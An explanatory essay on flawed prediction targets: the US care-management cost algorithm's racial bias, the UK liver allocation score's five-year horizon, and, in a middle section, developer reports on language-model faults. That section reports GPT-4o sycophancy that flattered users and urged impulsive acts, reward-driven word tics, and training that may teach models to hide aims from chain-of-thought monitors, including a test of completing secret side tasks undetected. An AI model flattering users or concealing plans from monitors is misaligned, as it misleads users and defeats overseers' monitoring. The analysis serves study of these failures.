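Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals rely on algorithms to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

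The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the system prompted their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

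The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to later costs, diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. They also knew the algorithm's inputs and what it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely learn about a commercial product.

Their test compared patients with the same score. If $R$ is the score and $H$ is a measure of health in the year that the score was meant to predict, a fair guide to need would satisfy

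$$E[H \mid R=r,\ \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R=r,\ \text{White}]$$

at every score $r$. The algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap in the usual blood sugar measure for diabetes was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research links to a 30% difference in death rates.

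The researchers then simulated how many places Black patients lost because of this. They compared a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated the swap until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

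The swaps behind the 46.5% figure relied on patients' health as it turned out, which no algorithm knows in advance. They also only replaced White patients with Black ones, and never brought in sick White patients from below the threshold. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. When the same researchers trained an algorithm to predict health, the Black share of its highest-risk group was 26.7%.

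### Why accuracy checks passed it

Developers normally test a cost predictor by comparing predicted costs with actual ones. This algorithm did well on that test, even when the researchers checked each race separately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who looked only at costs might even have concluded that the scores were slightly too high for White patients and slightly too low for Black patients, but not by enough to matter.

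Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the gap, including transport, inflexible jobs, lack of trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were.

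Comparing average costs and scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care also cost 12% more and their scores were slightly higher, so the system appeared to be directing help towards them.

The audit therefore needed a measure of health that did not come from spending. A count of diagnoses is only partly independent of spending, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer conditions on record. If Black patients' conditions go unrecorded more often, the count understates the gap. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's decision to record a disease, though they still exist only for patients who came in. These measures are all imperfect, but they showed a gap in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible.

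### Changing the target

Next, the researchers used the same method to train three algorithms, each with a different target. They trained the algorithms on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
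|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms selected patients with high costs and poor health, so a developer could have defended any of them on predictive performance. The racial makeup of the selected groups differed much more, with the Black share nearly twice as high when the algorithm predicted chronic conditions instead of total costs.

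Doctors corrected little of the original algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at each score level but picked them at random, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in these records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

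That result comes from the manufacturer's records, not from use in clinics. The researchers called the index a first step and hoped that a better version would reach customers in a later round of development and that other companies would follow. The health data in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggest that hospitals that can't change the target may still do better by withholding past costs and demographics from the model.

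### When cost is a reasonable target

An insurer setting money aside for next year's bills needs to predict cost itself, and the original algorithm did that well for both groups.

The case for using cost in a care programme is weaker, but Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable because one aim of the programme is to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most from it. Insurers also record costs for every patient in a single unit, while health has many dimensions and no agreed measure. The manufacturer was following common practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

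But these programmes do not seem to reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore probably the wrong target even for a hospital that only wanted to save money, which would do better to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment, predicting avoidable costs also raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

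### A liver score that stopped at five years

The British score's target, survival time, was in the right units but covered too short a period. In March 2018 the UK began offering most livers from donors who had died by brain-stem criteria to named patients on a national list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims, gaining more years of life from the livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

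The scheme ranks most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. A formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how long the patient would survive with this liver and without a transplant. One policy document from NHS Blood and Transplant describes the benefit as the difference between the two expected survival times. The technical definition from NHS Blood and Transplant is narrower, because it compares survival over five years only. If $T_1$ is survival with the transplant and $T_0$ is survival without it, the score is in effect

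$$E[\min(T_1,5)]-E[\min(T_0,5)]$$

In a hypothetical example where survival is known for certain, a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without a transplant and 12 with one. The benefit calculated for each patient depends on how many years ahead the calculation looks.

| Years counted | Benefit to the 30-year-old | Benefit to the 65-year-old | First in line |
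|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 65-year-old |
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 65-year-old |
| 14 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Tie |
| 20 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 35 − 3 = 32 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30-year-old |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years but comes second under the five-year rule. Doubling the horizon to ten years doesn't change their order, because the first term is the same for both patients as long as both would outlive the horizon with a new liver. The score then ranks them only by how soon they would die without one. Real survival times are uncertain, so a longer horizon would shift priorities more gradually than in this example.

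Most real patients are in a similar position. About 85% survive for five years after a transplant, so expected survival within that window is around 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measured need, even though accounting for survival after the transplant was supposed to be the main reason for introducing it. Younger patients tend to survive longer while they wait, which lowers their scores.

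The developers chose a five-year limit because they had no data for a longer period. A patient group had objected in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate what younger people stood to gain. Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated allocation in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, using past patients' registrations that they had kept out of the model-building. This is a sound way to check estimates of five-year survival, but it could not show whether five years was the right period.

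BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before the algorithm came into use, patients aged 26 to 39 already waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. The headline is misleading because the gap between the age groups had roughly quadrupled, not the wait itself.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found a fault in the UK's liver allocation score by changing one fact about a simulated patient at a time. When they added liver cancer to a patient with chronic liver disease, the score predicted longer survival without a transplant, about twice as long if the cancer was small, which lowered the patient's chance of an offer. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely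 received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

This fault arose because the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data, and not because of the target. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

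### The health service's response

The service revised the score's estimates in October 2022 to deal with the cancer problem but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 it also set the effect of the patient being in hospital to zero.

Olive McGowan, the service's chief nurse, defended the scheme's treatment of age, telling BBC News that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to the patients most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

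McGowan's argument is good if preventing deaths on the list comes first, because a score that mostly measures need then does roughly what its authors wanted. It is much weaker as a defence of a score meant to maximise years of life. The scheme's two aims conflict in a case like the invented one above, and the five-year limit settled the conflict without anyone openly deciding which aim should come first.

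In March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to an official review. Seven patient groups responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asking for an independent check of the algorithm, more weight on years gained after the first five, and some account of quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work by the second year, a kind of harm that neither term in the score measures.

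PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, describes the review's draft recommendations. Under these, the scheme would stop using age as an unadjusted variable, base priority on need, and measure need by more than the risk of death, possibly including quality of life. It would also have an appeals process for patients and a tool for calculating scores. Broadening the definition of need would be a bigger change than lengthening the horizon, because it would replace the construct as well as the proxy.

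Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers who had exposed the cancer problem.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three other ways to repair the bias against younger patients: collecting better data, constraining the algorithm so that the ages of recipients match an agreed aim, and removing age from the inputs. They like the last option least, although it is the easiest to explain to the public. Removing age would also leave the target unchanged, so the score would still favour whoever was likely to die soonest without a transplant.

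### Limits on what outsiders can learn

Which faults researchers can find depends largely on the data and tools they have access to. The US study needed scores, costs and medical records for the same people, and the researchers could publish only a synthetic version of the data because the originals were confidential. Examining the liver score required less access because a surgeon's team had built a web calculator for it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient on the waiting list, used the calculator to discover how strongly the score depended on age. But a calculator can only show how a score treats an invented patient, so it can't show how long real patients live.

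Each study also covers only one system. The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the US result was specific to one hospital, and the widespread use of cost as a target suggests that similar algorithms have similar faults. Neither study shows how common such faults are among prediction systems in general.

No one assigned patients to these systems at random, either. The liver score was introduced at the same time as the switch from regional to national sharing, and the pandemic disrupted transplants two years later. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the yearly figure ranged from 6% to 12%. It is hard to tell whether the score caused any of these changes, because national sharing alone could have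 helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers.

The same difficulty affects the US study in a less obvious way. If the care programme had quickly improved the health of the people it enrolled, their later blood tests would have understated their initial need. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

The repaired target is a better proxy than cost, but using it still means assuming that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most from the programme. An extra nurse may help some moderately sick people more than some very sick ones. Finding out who benefits most would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning places at random.

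### How data scientists settle on a target

In both cases the developers used data that were easy to get. Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is normal. In late 2023 they interviewed fifteen people, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for an hour each. Each participant described a past project and then worked through an invented one. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so they are not a representative sample.

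In the invented healthcare task, participants had to find patients with high "medical acuity", using whichever recorded outcome seemed best. One participant doubted that length of hospital stay was a good measure, because someone might spend 12 hours in an emergency department for reasons unrelated to illness, such as staffing or crowding. Similar reasoning could have raised doubts about using cost as a measure. It requires knowledge of how hospitals work, and an accuracy score would not have prompted it.

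Participants often improved a target by combining several outcomes. One tried to measure students' work ethic by subtracting the grades their test scores predicted from their actual grades. A student with predicted grades of 3.4 and actual grades of 2.9 would get −0.5. Students with low values were later more willing to copy homework, which is some evidence for the measure, but a low value could also come from illness, a part-time job or a strict teacher.

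It can be harder to get colleagues to accept a better measure. Another participant built a model of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when its results implied that their new features had not worked. The participant went back to a single outcome regarded as "hard data", while accepting that the combined measure was more valid.

Good measures can also be impractical to collect. A participant who worked on an online tutoring platform had proper reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools and did not want to take up lesson time with more tests. The participant instead predicted reading ability from an early lesson in the software, then checked the predictions against the available scores. The audit that exposed the cost algorithm was a larger version of this check. Developers can often run such a check before launch if someone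 has measured the construct for at least a few people.

The project on animal diseases relied on expert judgement instead of a test, and its definition took 20 to 30 revisions. Vets could recognise a dog with diabetes but could not state the rules for finding one in a database. Each time the vet found animals in the wrong group, the data scientist added or changed a rule, such as one about white blood cell counts.

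The coeliac project's data covered only patients who already looked ill to a doctor, and revising the definition could not fix that. The team considered several workarounds but abandoned the model when none was feasible.

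## Developers' reports of faults in released language models

When a released language model has a fault, its developer can examine evidence that outsiders can't, such as the rewards, the training data and the model's outputs during training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their findings from such investigations. Like medical case reports, their accounts describe the symptoms of a single case, the search for a cause and the treatment. They show that a fault occurred in a real product and suggest how. But the developer has rarely trained a second model without the fault for comparison, so the cause usually remains an inference.

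### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and no drop in test scores had drawn attention to them.

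The words became more frequent still with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

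$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins had risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them, although a playful prompt could explain some of them. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

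Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so they may have been rewarded for their general style. Training would still reinforce the mentions of goblins, because it reinforces every word in a rewarded answer.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet the words also appeared without that prompt. The researchers tracked mentions during training and found that the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rates started at 1% and 0.01% and both tripled, they would end at 3% and 0.03%. The words would still be rare in ordinary conversations, but many people would see them because hundreds of millions use ChatGPT.

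OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit further:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in the model's outputs.
4. Developers reuse some of these outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.
5. The model trained on those examples uses the word even more readily.

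The researchers found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5. They also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the words. The instruction does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes it, for users who want the creature words.

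There is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but weaker evidence that it caused their wider spread, because OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only that reward removed. If some other part of training favoured the words everywhere, mentions would also have risen both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Even if the reward was responsible, OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the habit spread through direct generalisation from the Nerdy prompt, the reuse of outputs, or both.

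OpenAI also does not explain why the models first began mentioning goblins, or why this reward favoured them over other playful words, though it says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Developers can remove the reward without knowing how the habit began, but they would need to know that to predict the next one.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that it praised everything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They describe a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", to which the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency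 to please the user sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called this "relatively thin" but compared the longer report that followed to a good postmortem of an outage.

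That longer report, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

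An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)P+wU$$

where $P$ is the primary reward, $U$ is a reward that reflects what users like, and $w$ is its weight. An honest answer scores 0.8 on $P$ and 0.5 on $U$, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins as long as $w$ is below one third. A change that gives $U$ a weight of 0.2 is therefore safe by itself, with totals of 0.74 for the honest answer and 0.66 for the flattering one. Two such changes together raise the weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

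OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore bound to do well. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it.

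People who tried the model by hand noticed more than the tests detected. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but says that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a stronger account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

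The company then changed its release checks. It promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
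- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises, and the April update was live too briefly to explain most of them.

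OpenAI made a more thorough repair in August 2025 with GPT-5, rating answers for sycophancy during training and using the ratings as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports average sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of conversations. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on tests that measure sycophancy in the same way, even if it still flatters people in ways the score misses. The figures from real users are more reassuring, but they also depend on how OpenAI identifies flattery.

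The pressure that produced the fault continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

It remains unclear how much each change contributed to the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI identified the weight on exchanges that users liked as the cause. The company itself said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To measure each change's contribution, it would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

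### Rewards that included the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating or hidden aims. Its value as evidence depends on keeping it out of the reward, which developers want to depend only on the task and the answer. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model can earn more by making its reasoning look good, and might stop writing down a plan to cheat while still carrying it out.

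Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. (An episode is one attempt at a task.) The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Months earlier, in a December 2025 note in its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic had said it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

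*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists two more lapses. An error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the graders in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

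A fault like this is easy to miss because the model still learns its tasks and its scores can look normal. Anthropic checked its training environments beforehand, but it was looking for reward hacks and for prompts that didn't match their rewards. Redwood Research speculates that many groups built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping reasoning out of all of them.

It also argues that a simple check would probably have been enough. If 8% of episodes are affected and someone inspects exactly what the reward code received in 100 random ones, the chance of seeing at least one faulty case is

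$$1-0.92^{100}\approx 99.98\%$$

The inspector would have to know that visible reasoning is a fault. The same check has only a 1% chance of catching an error in 0.01% of samples. Redwood Research therefore also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks to build.

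Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but that some effect on its ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets was plausible. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without being caught. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases when it reasoned at length, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same error, so this comparison can't show whether the error contributed. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make it worse at maths, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in its wording, though this test can't detect thoughts the model has learned to leave out.

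OpenAI found the same kind of mistake in its own training when it scanned past runs with a system it had built to detect automatically when a reward depends on reasoning. Some graders, language models that score outputs, had been able to read the reasoning. Those graders had scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's report on the incident.

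OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and it had more evidence than Anthropic. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. A score for how well the reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the exposure made no difference to this score, but it did not repeat this test for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning and did not find the changes it was looking for. In all but one of these experiments, it graded reasoning on more samples than in any affected release.

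Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only then. Since 1.5% of episodes were affected, that would be 15 episodes in a million, too few to noticeably change an average. In a large enough training run, though, the model might still learn not to mention the aim. (Redwood Research mistakenly gives the figure as 150 in a million, which makes the training pressure in this example look ten times stronger than it would be.) Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed such statements.

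Neither company could settle the question by reading the model's reasoning, because the suspected harm is that something is missing from that reasoning. OpenAI's retraining of the smaller case was the most informative step either company took, but it measured the outcome only as an overall score.

### How a fault passes to the next model

Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. The goblins in GPT-5.5's data are the clearest example of a fault travelling this way. A small calculation shows why removing the original reward may not end the problem at once. Let $p_n$ be the share of answers with a tic in one generation of a model, and let a fraction $s$ of the next generation's example answers come from that model. If the other examples are free of the tic, the new model copies its examples faithfully, and a reward then multiplies the tic by $g$, then

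$$p_{n+1}=g\,s\,p_n$$

as long as the tic is rare. With $s=0.4$ and $g=5$, it doubles every generation. If the developer removes the reward, $g$ falls to 1 and the tic shrinks to 40% of its previous level each time. A tic in 4% of answers would still be in 1.6% of them one generation later and 0.64% after two. Filtering the examples speeds this up.

OpenAI could filter out goblins by searching for the words, but no such search can find what a model leaves out of its reasoning. Anthropic notes that it trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things out could therefore survive in a model whose own rewards were never based on its reasoning. Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI's models. It thinks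 this inheritance could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, as could spillover, in which rewarding only the answers also changes the reasoning.

Nobody has measured how much of any suppressed reasoning passed between these models.

### How the faults came to light

Users exposed the flattery within two days because the update reached everyone at once and changed almost every conversation. The goblins took months to recognize as a fault because a single one seemed charming, and the pattern became clear only when someone counted the word and compared personalities. Users had no way to notice the exposed reasoning, which affected several releases of Anthropic's models and which OpenAI found in its own only through a scan built for the purpose. Ordinary performance scores were of little or no help in detecting any of these faults, and they were part of the reason for releasing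 the flattering model.

Companies also choose which incidents to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by the company's models, together with six reports from the previous six months. Even a published report can leave out important facts. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk update, saying the text could help people misuse models or reveal commercial secrets. OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether 15 episodes in a million could matter.

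The number of published incidents is weak evidence of how common such faults are, or of which company has more of them, because a developer that searches harder will have more to report. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning, it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI later reported that it had made the mistake too.

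## Case studies of wrong definitions in public agencies

Companies choose which of their models' faults to publish, but an official inquiry can compel a public agency to hand over its files. Those files can show how staff apply a wrong definition and what changes when the agency automates the job. Staff don't always apply a definition as written, which can limit the damage or add to it.

### Officials who bend the rules

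In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges who deal with the public face to face in effect make public policy, because they decide whom to arrest, suspend or help. Their rule books don't settle these decisions. In most welfare departments, the regulations were so encyclopedic and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones. Some situations are also too complicated for written instructions, and the public wants officials to be impartial but also to show compassion in special circumstances.

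Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, used this account to explain why automated decisions can be frustrating. When officials meet a case that the rule's writers didn't foresee, they can recognise that it is new, think about what the rule is for, and adjust the category before deciding. A trained classifier applies the boundary it already has, often with high confidence. The boundary can change only after someone has marked the decision as wrong and developers have retrained the model.

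One of their examples is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about how the company treated their breastfeeding photographs, it made an exception. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't actually eating, or if the child was older. They debated the reasons for each option and worked out a boundary. Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity, and these removed several kinds of borderline photographs without anyone reconsidering the boundary.

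According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, training a model for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, and the model may give no signal when it is in a rare situation. If a group makes up 1% of cases, a model can be wrong about every member of it and still be 99% accurate.

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote about the classifiers of 2019, and the contrast they drew is weaker for language models. A developer can tell a language model to consider a rule's purpose before deciding, and *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* found that such models do take purpose into account. But deciding one hard case doesn't normally change the model's parameters, so the model may handle the next one differently or repeat the same mistake.

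### What bureaucracy protects people from

Officials who are free to adjust a category can also do so for bad reasons. Lipsky describes prison guards who reported inmates for "silent insolence", which could be just a dirty look. In Boston, housing inspectors had to make several attempts to contact people who had complained. Some learned to telephone when nobody was likely to be home, and after three failed visits they could drop the case. They met the requirement but avoided the contact it was meant to ensure, much as a model can game its tests.

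Lipsky blames working conditions more than the workers' character. Officials with too many clients and too little time have to simplify, and society's prejudices are a ready-made way to do it. The results then seem to confirm the prejudice. If police watch Black teenagers more closely, they arrest more of them, and the arrests look like proof that the extra attention was justified.

Busy officials also rethink their categories less often than Alkhatib and Bernstein's contrast suggests. Lipsky reports a study of legal aid lawyers interviewing clients. In interviews that averaged 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted 10.4 times and the clients 3.8 times. The lawyers worked through intake forms designed around familiar types of case, so they learned little about anything else, which seemed to confirm that all their clients' problems were of those types.

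In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain how bureaucracies try to restrain such habits. Fixed rules are meant to ensure that similar people get similar decisions. Officials have to give reasons, and people can challenge a decision and correct the information behind it. The chapter argues that when an algorithm replaces part of an organisation, its decisions should come with reasons too. It rejects the common defence that human minds are also black boxes, since that is why organisations require officials to give reasons.

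The chapter also separates two meanings of "arbitrary", following the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply the rules inconsistently, or because the rule has no good reason behind it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. Software can fix inconsistency, but if the rule is baseless, the software applies it to everyone.

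Automation can also remove the place where an official would have recorded an exception. In one system for deciding who qualified for a state-funded carer, assessors recorded whether the person had any foot problems. One assessor entered "no" for someone whose foot had been amputated. The answer was literally correct, but the form had no field for the amputation.

Variation between officials can sometimes help claimants. Suppose each official has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual claim. If a second official independently reviews every rejection, only 9% of such claimants lose twice. If software rejects all claims of that type, running it again rejects them all a second time. The advantage of a second official disappears if the officials share a prejudice, because the second is then likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Sending appeals to a different model may not help either,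 since researchers have found that models' errors are often correlated.

### Response time and New York's fire stations

In the 1970s New York City used a computer model from RAND, a think tank known for military research, to identify fire stations it could close to save money without much loss of protection. The Markup's *How Certain Algorithms to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed* retells the story from a book by the journalist Joe Flood. Officials had previously judged stations by measures such as deaths and property damage, but RAND's models relied mainly on response time, which is how long a truck takes to arrive after a fire company hears of a fire.

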